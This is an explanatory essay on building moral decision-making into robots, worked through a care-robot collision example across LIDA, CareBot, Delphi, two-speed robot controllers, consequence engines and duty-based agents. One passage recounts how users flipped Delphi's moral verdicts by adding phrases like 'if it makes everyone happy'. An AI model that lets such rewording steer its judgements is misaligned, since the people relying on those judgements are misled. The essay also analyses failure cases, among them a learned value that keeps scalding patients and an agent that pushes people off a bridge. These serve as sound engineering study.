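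The rule against stealing is weaker here than an ordinary prohibition. It can stop the timer but cannot rule out the proposal, which may come up again in the next cycle. A strong objection can still outlast a weak proposal and lead to better ones, such as asking the company for a second licence. Wallach, Allen and Franklin acknowledge that one could see this process as a mere battle of urges, but they count it as deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons.

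LIDA's designers also want it to imagine outcomes. Wallach and colleagues describe an architect who has to fit a house onto a wooded plot while saving as many trees as possible. The architect tries out floor plans in the workspace, judges each by practical, aesthetic and moral criteria, and chooses one before anyone cuts down a tree. The care robot could test a turn in the same way if it had time.

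### How an argument starts, and how it becomes a habit

Deliberation usually begins because a situation seems new. If no learned response fits well, the situation keeps drawing attention, and proposals and objections come up. A robot that has braked for hundreds of people while carrying linen has a well-practised response to a person in its path. If it is carrying soup instead, the situation may still seem familiar enough for it to brake without deliberating. Perceived novelty is therefore a poor guide to moral importance when one small difference determines who gets hurt.

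Through automatization, a repeated choice can become a fast response. For example, some software licences allow one copy at the office and another at home. If you meet such licences often enough, copying becomes a scheme with this kind of licence as its context, and you can then choose it in a single cycle. Wallach and colleagues add that deliberation must already have allowed the action at least once. This is a useful safeguard, but a bad habit can still start from one mistaken deliberation.

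Rules become automatic in a different way. LIDA learns from every broadcast, and if a rule comes up in many similar situations, LIDA may form a new node for it, such as "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it". Over time this node acquires links to negative feelings. The next time LIDA has a chance to copy unlicensed software, the node is already part of the percept and keeps proposers from suggesting the copy.

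This lets the system skip the whole argument, but it may also keep the system from considering an exception. Suppose a care robot has learned not to enter a patient's room when the door is closed. If it hears someone fall inside, the learned node may keep it from even proposing to go in.

LIDA can correct habits by comparing results with predictions. With each action it creates an expectation codelet, which brings any difference between the expected and actual outcomes to attention. If the care robot brakes and the patient unexpectedly cries out, the robot becomes less likely to brake like this in similar situations, but the patient may already have been harmed. This correction also doesn't help with the closed door, because a robot that never proposes to enter can't check what happens when it does. Designers can fill the fast layer in other ways, including with hand-written rules.

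### Ending the argument in time

Proposals and objections could alternate forever. LIDA has two mechanisms to prevent this, and Wallach and colleagues planned a third. Each time an idea comes to attention, the activation of the codelet behind it falls, so the idea is less likely to come to attention again. The timekeeper also gives each new proposal a little less time than the last. The third mechanism is a supervising process that would detect when an argument had gone on long enough and choose an option.

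An attention codelet can also track the deadline for a decision, and its activation rises as the deadline nears. Each reminder takes more time off the timer, so the agent may have to act while it still has objections.

In an example with invented values, the care robot makes its first proposal at 0.1 s, and objections and new proposals then alternate every 0.1 s. The timer starts at 0.3 s and shrinks by 20% at each restart.

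| Time | What the robot broadcasts | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | Proposal: brake hard | Starts at 300 ms |
| 0.20 s | Objection: the soup may scald the patient | Stops |
| 0.30 s | Proposal: turn | Restarts at 240 ms |
| 0.40 s | Objection: this may knock the person down | Stops |
| 0.50 s | Proposal: brake hard | Restarts at 192 ms |
| 0.69 s | No further objection | Runs out, and the robot brakes |

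After *n* objections, the choice comes at

*T*(*n*) = 0.1 + 0.2*n* + 0.3 × 0.8^*n*

This gives a decision time of 0.40 s with no objections, 0.54 s with one and 0.69 s with two. A third objection, perhaps another about the soup, delays the choice to 0.85 s, which is past the 0.81 s deadline. If the robot then brakes hard, it hits the person at about 0.5 m/s.

Whether the soup comes up a second time may depend on a small difference in the objection's starting activation, even when the danger to the patient is the same. Suppose the objection loses a quarter of its activation each time it comes to attention, and needs 0.5 to win. If it starts at 0.70, it still has 0.53 the second time and wins, but if it starts at 0.65, it has only 0.49 and loses, so the robot stops in time.

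Gentle braking has a deadline of 0.43 s, so it has to be the first proposal and meet no objection. Even one objection delays the choice to 0.54 s. The order of proposals therefore partly determines which ones the robot can still carry out.

Shrinking timers guarantee that deliberation ends. With these values, the sixth proposal gets only 98 ms, less than the next objection needs to arrive, so the robot has to choose by 1.20 s, which is much too late here. If the timer shrank by 31% instead of 20%, the latest possible choice would come at 0.80 s, just within the deadline. But the fourth proposal would then get less than 0.1 s of scrutiny. Alternatively, the deadline codelet could cut only the fourth timer, from 154 ms to under 110 ms.

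These times are optimistic, because a cycle at human speed takes 300 ms from sensing to acting. If the first proposal came at 0.3 s, two objections would delay the choice to 0.89 s. An alarm would have started the brakes long before that, and the slower process would then decide whether to continue braking. Designers have ways other than a timer to resolve this conflict between the alarm and the slower process.

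### When the objectors fall silent

The timer running out means only that no objection won the competition for attention in time. There may have been no good reason against the action. But an objection may also have lost activation after coming up too often, or arrived after a shortened timer had run out, or there may have been no codelet to detect the problem. Wallach and colleagues expect that moral deliberation will need attention codelets sensitive to morally relevant information, for instance in people's faces and voices, and that someone will have to design them. If nobody designs one for hot liquids near people, the care robot can deliberate for a long time without objecting to the soup.

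Wallach and colleagues call LIDA morally neutral. Its agents, like people, may act on strongly reinforced impulses without considering what others need, and the mechanisms described above would work equally well for a robot that learned to put its delivery schedule first. Links to feelings such as shame or fear can make some objections, such as one against killing, very hard to overcome. But the agent would need experience to form those links, which Wallach, Allen and Franklin compare to the moral education of a young adult. If it gained that experience on a hospital ward, patients would suffer from its mistakes.

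Like LIDA, people act without final certainty. Wallach and colleagues note that moral deliberation seldom answers every objection, even with plenty of time. A record of which objections came up, and which remained when the robot acted, would be more useful to someone judging the finished robot than the fact that the argument ended.

### A simulated CareBot

Madl and Franklin (2015) applied LIDA to a care robot in *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture*, a chapter in Trappl's collection *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems*. They considered a full ethical theory too hard to implement, so they proposed to simplify the problem by limiting what the robot can do.

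Madl and Franklin's CareBot has a speed limit and may carry only light objects, because a slow and weak robot can do less harm. At the level of fast responses, designers can leave out dangerous movements, such as a full swing of the arm, and a negative feeling can block an action at the last moment. At the deliberative level, the robot could recall rules from memory and simulate the results of its options. Above that, it could in principle examine the rules themselves, for instance by using Kant's categorical imperative to test whether one could want everyone to act on a rule. Madl and Franklin considered this last step beyond the computing power and cognitive models of the time.

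They also saw a limit to simulation, because a utilitarian robot would have to estimate how each action makes each person feel. They proposed limiting how many people the robot considers and how long it spends, after which it would fall back on its learned values. In the soup case, three actions and two people require six simulations. At 0.1 s each, these take 0.6 s, which is within the deadline, but a third person nearby would raise the total to nine simulations and 0.9 s.

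The CareBot exists only in a simple two-dimensional simulation with patients, a kitchen and a power outlet. It can fetch food, drinks and medicine, and call a carer if a patient's vital signs stop. In one example, it has just carried food to a patient when another calls out. Each fact forms a coalition. Madl and Franklin write that the one about the nearby patient would presumably win, and the robot would hand over the food. If the call were a medical emergency, a special detector would give the call's coalition much more activation, and the robot would attend to the caller instead.

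Madl and Franklin then imagine that the first patient is diabetic and has asked for a very sugary dessert. A sugar detector could activate a "concern" node, which would lead the robot to contact a carer or doctor instead of handing over the dessert. If it couldn't reach anyone, it would have to deliberate about whether to respect the patient's wishes or protect their health. It might ask the patient to wait until someone arrives.

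CareBot could not have done this last part. Madl and Franklin had implemented the physical limits, the limits on fast responses, and single-cycle choice. They had not implemented the rules, the simulated consequences, or deliberation over many cycles, although the earlier IDA program did have such deliberation. So the simulation covers only the fast half of a dual-process system and doesn't show how the robot would handle an argument like the one about the soup.

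For testing, Madl and Franklin borrowed test-driven development from software engineering, where programmers write the tests before the code. Each moral test would simulate a situation and list acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. If a person falls, for example, the robot should call for help at once, check vital signs and injuries, and get an ambulance if necessary. Developers would rerun all the tests after every change. If a new recharging routine sent the robot to the power outlet while someone lay on the floor, the test for falls would fail. Madl and Franklin suggested legal cases and UNESCO's bioethics casebooks as sources for tests.

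This is a sensible way to catch old mistakes that come back, but it covers only situations somebody thought of. Madl and Franklin also proposed running the tests while the robot is in use and switching it off if it fails any of them. Switching it off could be dangerous if a patient is leaning on it. They don't report any results from such tests, so the chapter presents a design with a small demonstration and gives no evidence of how often CareBot would choose well.

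### How much of LIDA exists

In 2010, parts of LIDA were running and others existed only as designs. LIDA had no theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend, which a care robot would need to tell whether the person ahead has seen it. Each robot also needs its own version of LIDA, adapted to its sensors, movements and motivations. In 2011, Wallach, Allen and Franklin wrote that nobody had fully implemented LIDA or any comparable architecture, so it was impossible to know whether such systems could cope with complex surroundings. By the time of the CareBot chapter, LIDA could control only software agents, and work to connect it to a physical robot, the PR2, was under way.

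Hajdas's bachelor's thesis, *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (2025), reviewed nine implemented systems for moral reasoning. Hajdas searched for LIDA by name, along with the better-known architectures ACT-R and Soar. No architecture appeared twice, so at most one of the nine systems used LIDA. The review excluded purely conceptual work and anything with a neural network, so it may have missed later research on LIDA.

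All nine systems chose from small sets of possible actions. In one, the agent's only decision was which of two coloured keys to fetch. Four of the studies described no formal validation, and none used a shared benchmark. Of the six systems designed as moral agents, only one, a conversational program, had a dedicated validation, in which 64 people rated how ethical, persuasive and engaging it seemed.

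## Building the fast response

LIDA's architecture has a place for fast responses, but a designer still has to supply their content. The designer can write the care robot's responses by hand, let the robot learn them from reward and punishment, train a classifier on people's moral judgements, or train a small model to copy a slower one. All four methods can give an answer within 0.81 s, so the choice depends mostly on the errors each one produces.

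### Hand-written reflexes

A designer can write a reflex as a single rule, such as "if a person is in the path and closer than 1 m, brake hard". Once the robot has recognised the person, it only has to compare a few readings with stored thresholds, which takes well under a millisecond. LIDA's alarms are similar, except that the agent learns the danger pattern.

The threshold of 1 m is enough if the person stands still. At 1.5 m/s, the robot covers 0.23 m while its sensors and motors respond and another 0.56 m while braking hard, so it needs 0.79 m to stop. If the person is walking towards it at 0.5 m/s, it needs 1.24 m, and with a 1 m threshold it would still be moving at 0.6 m/s when they collide. Raising the threshold to 1.3 m prevents the collision, but the robot will then brake hard more often for people who would have stepped aside, and may spill soup each time.

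Hand-written reflexes fail in situations that their rules don't cover. The rules need separate conditions for the soup, a lid on the bowl, a patient within splashing distance and a wet floor. Ten such yes-or-no conditions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Hand-written control code can also become very long. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid robot maker Figure reports that a learned network for balance and movement replaced 109,504 lines of its C++ code, even though that code didn't have to compare harms such as a burn and a fall.

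Faults in a reflex are at least easy to find. The robot may behave well at one distance and badly at a distance 10 cm shorter, but it repeats the mistake whenever the same condition holds. A log can record which reflex fired, so an engineer can change that reflex's code and rerun the tests.

A reflex can also block an action or start deliberation. *PRISM* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI with several moral perspectives, counts even habitual checks on impulses as reflexes. The care robot could have one that blocks sharp turns while it is carrying hot liquid. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* discusses a proposal to use reflex-like triggers to start ethical processing, a step its own design assumes. In the soup case, a reflex may be better suited to starting deliberation than to choosing a response, because a rule that detects hot liquid near a patient is easier to write than one that determines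 what to do about it.

### Learned action values

A robot can also store a model-free value for each action in each kind of situation and choose the action with the highest value. At run time it only has to look up and compare a few numbers. After each action, the usual learning rule updates the value:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

As before, "brake hard" starts at 0.8, α is 0.1 and a scald scores −1. A safe stop scores +1, and "turn" has a value of 0.4. The robot brakes hard with soup and scalds a patient, and then makes two safe stops with linen. The value of "brake hard" changes as follows:

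| Event | Update | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Scald | 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.8) | 0.62 |
| Safe stop | 0.62 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.62) | 0.658 |
| Safe stop | 0.658 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.658) | 0.692 |

After four more safe stops, the value is back at about 0.8. If one hard stop in ten scalds someone, the value will stay around 0.8, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and the robot would keep braking hard and scalding people. Three scalds in a row would lower the value to 0.31, below that of turning, but the robot would then also start to turn when carrying linen, even though braking is the right choice then.

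Separate values for soup and linen would solve this problem, but the robot would have to learn each value from separate experience. With ten yes-or-no features and three possible actions, it would have 3,072 values to learn. A neural network can generalise between similar situations, but a correction for soup may then also change what the robot does with linen.

Simulation can spare patients the robot's early mistakes. Figure trained its balance network in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, but that network had recorded human movements to match. For the soup case, someone has to decide how bad a burn is compared with a fall. If the reward leaves out spills, the robot won't learn to avoid them, however long it trains.

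These faults are harder to notice than those of a reflex because the robot does well most of the time. They may show up as occasional harm at a steady rate, or as a habit that persists after the ward has changed. The stored value doesn't help explain them, since a value of 0.692 could result from burns, falls or late deliveries. An engineer can lower the value by hand, but later safe stops will push it up again unless the engineer also changes the reward or separates the situations.

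### Classifiers trained on moral judgements

A moral classifier learns to predict how people would judge an action. The best-known example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Its developers trained a language model with 11 billion parameters on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. A user typed in an action, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". It could take some context into account. For example, it returned a negative verdict for killing a bear but a positive one for killing a bear to save your child.

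Users soon found that they could turn a condemnation into approval by adding a phrase like "if it makes everyone happy". The fault typically appears this way, when a rewording that should not matter changes the verdict. A care robot would have a further problem, because it has to describe the scene before it can classify anything. "Braking for a person ahead" sounds harmless, but "braking with hot soup next to a patient" may not. The program that writes the description therefore strongly influences the verdict, and running it also takes time.

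*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* reports the criticism that systems that imitate human judgements lack transparent justification and often reflect public moral views that may encode social biases. Developers can correct a bad verdict by adding new judgements and retraining, but they then have to check whether other verdicts have changed.

Two kinds of model have largely replaced Delphi. General-purpose language models can judge an action and give reasons, while smaller classifiers answer narrower questions, such as whether a chatbot's reply is safe to display. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a self-published guide for engineers, Roitman (2026) puts the typical delay at 0.5 to 5 s for language models and 10 to 70 ms for specialised models on comparable hardware. He adds that the exact gap depends on factors such as model size and input length.

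The care robot has to choose gentle braking within 0.43 s, and even the fastest of these language models would take longer than that. A specialised classifier that takes 70 ms per option could check hard braking, gentle braking and turning in 0.21 s. But Roitman's figures are for software decisions in general, such as spam filtering and choosing a tool, so they aren't evidence that a classifier of that size can make good moral judgements. His guide also treats sensitivity to framing as a problem for such models, so Delphi's faster successors may share its weakness.

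### A small model that copies a slow one

In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, a fast model learns to copy the decisions of a slow one. The slow model draws up a "moral map" of each case, showing who is affected and what is at stake, then filters out inadmissible arguments, weighs the rest and decides. Engineers call this kind of copying knowledge distillation, with the slow model as the teacher and the fast one as the student, and it is well established outside ethics. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) had already compared a neural network that efficiently mimics an expert to an intuitive System 1 response.

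At run time, the robot needs only one pass through the small student model. The teacher model doesn't run in parallel, so it doesn't check the student's answer before the robot acts on it.

The proposal doesn't specify what the student should learn from. It could learn from the moral maps, which contain the teacher's arguments and their weights, but if it needs a map as input, it can't respond until the slow model has drawn one. The student could instead learn directly from the state of the ward, which is quicker, but it would then have to work out which features matter. A mixture of the two is also possible.

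A student that copies the teacher's answers without the reasons may pick up the wrong feature. Suppose the teacher has worked through 1,000 cases in which someone steps in front of a robot carrying soup. The teacher chose gentle braking in the 980 cases where a patient sat close enough to be scalded, and hard braking in the other 20. The student can match the teacher 98% of the time by learning to brake gently whenever the robot is carrying soup.

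Then someone steps out 1.2 m ahead of the robot in an otherwise empty corridor. Hard braking would stop the robot 0.41 m short of the person, and no patient is near enough to be scalded. The student brakes gently and hits the person at 0.55 m/s. Mistakes like this are hard to find because they occur only when soup is present without a nearby patient, and the two normally go together. The student would make a similar mistake if the hospital started putting lids on its soup bowls. A teacher with information about the lids could stop advising against hard braking at once, whereas the student would need new training examples.

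*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* raises much the same objection to other systems, arguing that deliberation can change how one understands a situation, so that weights learned beforehand no longer apply. This is a good argument, but it also counts against the paper's own fast model. The paper's best answer is to train student models for narrow, well-understood settings, such as surgical triage or drone delivery, where they have less need to generalise, though a hospital ward is less predictable than these settings.

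The student also inherits the teacher's mistakes and adds its own. If the teacher is right in 95% of cases and the student agrees with it in 95%, the student could be right in as few as 90%. To correct an error, engineers have to fix the teacher and then retrain the student. This is hypothetical, because the paper offers a conceptual design and not a working system.

### Robot controllers with two speeds

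Robot makers already combine a slow model with a fast one, but they do it to control motors smoothly. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, can interpret many kinds of scene but are too slow for this. *OpenHelix* (2025) gives the example of RT-2, which had 55 billion parameters and ran at 1 to 3 Hz (updates per second), compared with around 50 Hz for a lightweight controller.

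Figure's *Helix* describes a robot controller with two networks. System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, runs at 7 to 9 Hz. It condenses the scene and the instruction into a list of numbers and keeps the latest version in shared memory. System 1, a network with 80 million parameters, reads this list together with new camera images and controls the robot's upper body at 200 Hz.

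*GR00T N1* (2025) presents a similar model by NVIDIA. Its slow part runs at 10 Hz, and its fast part produces motor actions at 120 Hz. The model generates 16 actions at a time, which takes 63.9 ms on an L40 data-centre graphics card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* also pairs an action model with a reasoning model.

Between updates of the slow model, the fast one acts on an old assessment. Suppose a care robot uses Helix, and the frail person steps out just after System 2 has taken in an image. The person first appears in the next image. If each assessment takes a full cycle, System 2 finishes assessing that image 0.22 to 0.29 s after the person stepped out. By then System 1 has sent 44 to 57 commands based on an assessment that the path was clear. The robot may have travelled 0.43 m, which leaves as little as 0.14 s to choose gentle braking. With GR00T N1, the delay could reach 0.2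 s.

System 1 receives new images during this time and may already be slowing down, if its training covered such scenes. But the danger to the patient next to the soup may not affect the decision until System 2's next assessment. Figure trains System 1 on assessments with the same delay as in use, so that it learns to cope with the lag. This probably helps most with ordinary movements. To handle a sudden emergency, System 1 would also need training examples in which the old assessment had become dangerously wrong.

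Designers can make the gap longer or shorter. In *Fast-in-Slow* (2025), one output of the slow system guides the fast one for a set number of steps, partly because the robot's hardware can't run both at once. Faster hardware and software have since shortened the delay. NVIDIA (2026) kept the two systems in GR00T N1.7, and Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports that the whole model runs in 39.9 ms on an onboard robot computer, down from 125 ms. A care robot would travel 6 cm in that time.

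Some of the slow thinking has moved into a separate program. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, presented in November 2026, predicts the next few seconds of video together with the movements that lead to them. A smaller version takes 124 ms per prediction on a humanoid's own computer, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). For complex tasks, NVIDIA adds a reasoning model that divides the work into steps and monitors progress. With it, robots assembled three kinds of toy in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 without it, according to the Russian news report *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). But in a waste-sorting task, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions (Infobae, 2026), enough time for a care robot to travel over 10 m.

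### Which of these systems make moral decisions

Helix and GR00T have the two-speed structure but don't make moral decisions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) explains the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft's autopilot, has no ethics added to its software, but its designers had to consider safety. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning to decide.

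Robots running Helix or GR00T are implicit ethical agents at most. In Figure's demonstrations, Helix 02 picks a single pill out of a box and pushes exactly 5 ml out of a syringe, but neither task involves deciding whether a patient should have that pill or dose. Figure's tests of the later Helix 2.5 in 30 homes also measured whether the robot completed its tasks. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that a run counted as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety or if the robot folded a towel badly.

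These robots may still pick up some considerate behaviour. Helix learned from about 500 hours of people operating robots remotely, and GR00T 2 mostly from video of people at work. If those people slowed down near others, a robot may do the same. On the broad view of Wallach and colleagues, slowing down near someone already puts a value into practice. But a designer can't rely on a copied habit when the robot has to choose between the person ahead and the patient next to the soup.

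Delphi makes moral judgements only about actions that someone describes to it, and it doesn't control a robot. Madl and Franklin's CareBot takes patients' needs into account when it acts, but only in a simulation. The system proposed in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* would make moral decisions at two speeds, but it hasn't been built.

### Choosing between the four sources

| Source | Speed | Coverage | Reasons | Correction |
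|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reflex | Under 1 ms after recognition | Situations that someone wrote down | The condition that fired | Change one rule and retest |
| Learned action value | Under 1 ms from a table, longer from a network | Situations similar to past experience | None, only a number | Change the reward or the situations, then retrain |
| Moral classifier | 10–70 ms for a small one, plus time to describe the scene | Almost anything words can describe, but unreliably | None, only a verdict | Add judgements and retrain |
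| Copy of a slow model | Possibly similar to a small classifier, but untested | Situations similar to the teacher's cases | The teacher's, reconstructed afterwards | Correct the teacher, then retrain the copy |

A designer can combine these sources. For the care robot, a reflex is the best choice for hard braking because it has to work even when everything else is late, and an engineer can read and correct it. A copied model could start gentle braking earlier, while there is still enough room, if it has proved reliable in simulation. The reflex would then need a trigger that depends on speed. With a fixed threshold of 1 m, it would make the robot brake hard even when it was already slowing gently and had room to stop, which might spill the soup on the patient.

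## Building deliberation that can be interrupted

Once the care robot has a fast response ready, it can use the time before the deadline to look for a better one. Deliberation may not finish by then, because the list of possible actions can be long, each prediction takes time, and people keep moving while the robot computes. Whether to deliberate at all is a separate decision.

Researchers have built two forms of deliberation. In one, a robot simulates each action and compares the outcomes. In the other, an agent reasons from explicit duties, such as a duty to rescue someone.

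### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. It runs alongside the ordinary controller, so the robot can still drive without it. The engine takes the robot's possible next actions one at a time, simulates what would happen to the robot and any person nearby, and rates the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). After the engine has tested every action, an ethical rule weights the actions and passes the result to the controller.

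In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the person. Here the robot moves right and bumps into the person, which keeps them out of the hole.

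This rule works when only one person is at risk. In the soup case two people are at risk, and the rule doesn't determine whose danger counts for more.

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 m with a virtual hole 60 cm square. One robot had the engine, and others stood in for people. The stand-ins drove straight ahead at about 7 cm/s and avoided obstacles, but couldn't detect the hole. The engine ran on a laptop, about 600 times faster than real time, and started a new round of simulations every 0.5 s. In that time it could simulate about 300 s of movement, enough to follow 30 actions for 10 s each. Each action was a drive to a point on a grid. When a simulation showed that a stand-in was in danger, the engine gave more value to points closer to that stand-in.

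On its own, the robot always got past the hole to its destination. When one stand-in was heading for the hole, the robot left its route and drove into the stand-in's path. This set off the stand-in's obstacle avoidance, which turned it away from the hole every time.

### When two people need help

In a third trial, two stand-ins started at equal distances from the hole. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, reports that over 33 runs the robot saved one stand-in in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it clearly had time to save one. The videos showed that it sometimes started towards one stand-in, noticed the other almost at once and changed course, and lost so much time that it reached neither.

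Winfield and colleagues attribute the failures to symmetry. The engine favoured neither stand-in, and the successes came from chance differences, such as one of them starting slightly earlier. But symmetry alone would not stop a robot that kept to its first choice from rescuing one of them. The more basic problem is probably that the engine had no memory. It decided again from scratch every half second, without accounting for the rescue the robot had already begun, so a small change in the measurements could reverse the decision. If the robot drove towards one stand-in for half a second and then drove back, it lost a second, during which both stand-ins moved 7 cm closer to the hole.

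The care robot could lose time in the same way. Suppose it first decides at 0.6 s and then keeps alternating between hard braking and turning, so that it brakes only half the time. It slows at an average of 1 m/s² and hits the person at about 0.7 m/s, unless the short turns carry it clear. If it had kept braking, it would have stopped 0.31 m short of the person.

Starting afresh also has the advantage of correcting errors. The engine assumed that the stand-ins would move in straight lines, which they didn't, and each restart used their actual positions. A designer should therefore keep updating the facts, but make the robot slower to change its decision.

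One remedy is a rule for choosing between the two people. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left this out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds rather than engineering ones. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide who deserves help first, but a weaker reason for leaving out a rule such as "finish the rescue you have started", which doesn't rank anyone.

A reader of Winfield's blog suggested another remedy, from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*. Asimov's robots choose at random between two equal harms and then stick to the choice. The random choice would not be enough without the commitment, because a robot that tossed a new coin every half second would head the same way four times in a row only one time in eight.

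### An ethical layer with fewer options

A third remedy is to let the robot switch only for a clear improvement. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) included this requirement when they extended the consequence engine. Their "ethical layer" checks the controller's proposals before the robot carries them out. They tested it with two NAO humanoid robots, one standing in for a human, in a 3 by 2.5 m arena with two destinations, one designated as dangerous.

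The robot first uses the direction of the human's gaze to work out where they are going. It then considers at most five places to walk to: the two destinations and three points along the human's predicted path. It drops any that it can't reach before the human does. Vanderelst and Winfield defend the short list by citing a study in which people seemed to evaluate no more than two or three strategies at a time. A short list keeps the robot responsive, but the limit on how many strategies people evaluate doesn't show that the robot's list will include the best option.

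Next, the layer simulates each action. It assumes that both robots walk in straight lines and stop if they come within 0.5 m of each other. Each robot's safety depends on its final distance *d*, in metres, from the dangerous place:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives a safety value of 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the human's safety value is 0.75 or less, which means they end up within about 36 cm of the danger, the action's score equals the human's safety value. Otherwise, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys any order the human has given.

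Vanderelst and Winfield intended this formula to put human safety first, but it doesn't always do so. When there is no order, a rescue that leaves the robot 10 cm from the danger scores 0.18. Letting the human stop 20 cm from the danger scores 0.38, so the robot would leave them there.

The layer repeats these steps about once a second and imposes the best action if it leads the next best by at least 0.2. In four experiments, the robot behaved as intended. It kept away from the danger when nobody needed help, but walked towards it when ordered to. It intercepted a human who was heading for the danger, even when this meant disobeying an order, and carried out the order once the human had stopped. The experiments were small, with traces of five trials in each, and the layer had been designed for every situation tested.

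The 0.2 margin was meant to stop noise from causing needless switching. Vanderelst and Winfield did not test it with two people in danger. If both rescues scored the same, neither would lead by 0.2, so the robot would continue towards its original destination and help no one. The robot therefore needs a way to break the tie at the start, and a margin that applies only when it considers abandoning a rescue.

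### Reasoning from duties

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that ethics based on consequences are easier to build into a robot than ethics based on duties, because a simulation can estimate consequences. Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, presents a way to build in duties as well. Her simulated agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may push people off the bridge by colliding with them, and people also sometimes fall into the water and drown unless the agent pulls them out.

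The agent reasons with default rules, which link a fact to a duty and hold unless a stronger reason defeats them. "Someone is in the water" supports a duty to rescue, and "someone is on the bridge" supports a duty not to push. The philosopher John Horty developed the underlying logic. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) builds on it too, citing the advantage that each inference is also an explicit justification for the decision.

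At every time step, Dargasz's agent collects the duties that follow from the facts and checks whether any single action satisfies them all. If none does, the duties conflict, and the agent follows the one with the higher priority, or picks one at random if it hasn't learned a priority yet. If the duty is to achieve something, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that task takes control. If it is a prohibition, the delivery network stays in control but can't choose the forbidden actions. For example, if someone is on the bridge directly below the agent, it can't move down, but it can still move in the other directions, wait, or try to pull someone out of the water.

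The agent starts with no duties. When it acts wrongly, a "moral judge" (another program in these experiments) names the duty the agent neglected and the fact that supports that duty. The agent adds this as a rule and ranks it above the rules it had just followed.

After training, Dargasz ran 1,000 simulated episodes. The agent delivered the package every time and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes where someone ended up in the water. Its two duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and it pushed people off the bridge 44 times, because the judge had trained it to put rescue first.

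For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent to maximise a weighted sum of rewards for making deliveries, rescuing people and not pushing anyone. This agent made 874 rescues and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where the person on the shore would fall in, and it waited there. This explains the larger number of rescues, but knowing that location would be of little use on a different map.

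Dargasz defends the first agent's priority on the assumption that the judge can't estimate how long the drowning person will last. That is reasonable, but the comparison still reveals a gap in reasoning from ranked duties. The ranking determines which duty takes priority but doesn't show that a short wait would satisfy both. A designer could fill this gap by having the agent simulate the wait before treating the duties as incompatible.

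The agent can also have the same problem as the e-pucks. Dargasz included the random choice to prevent paralysis like that of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally tempting piles of hay. But the agent makes a new random choice at every step, so it could change direction repeatedly before it has learned a priority.

Prohibitions caused a different kind of failure. On a map with two bridges, a person stood permanently on the bridge on the shorter route. Dargasz had trained the delivery network without the prohibition on pushing. Once she switched the prohibition on, the agent kept trying to step onto the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. After she retrained the network with the prohibition in force, the agent used the other bridge and always delivered the package. A deliberative process that only forbids actions can therefore leave a robot stuck, even when a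 good alternative exists.

### How much computation a moral problem needs

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how the computation needed to solve a moral problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*². Choosing the single best action is tractable because each extra action adds one evaluation. Choosing the best plan that combines actions is much harder, because the combined outcome may differ from the sum of the actions' separate outcomes and may depend on their order.

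| What the robot compares | 3 actions | 4 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Combinations, ignoring order | 7 | 15 | 1,023 |
| Combinations in every order | 15 | 64 | 9,864,100 |

At 0.1 s per evaluation, the care robot could compare three single actions in 0.3 s. With four actions, evaluating every ordered sequence of one or more, without repeats, would take 6.4 s. With ten, it would take more than 11 days.

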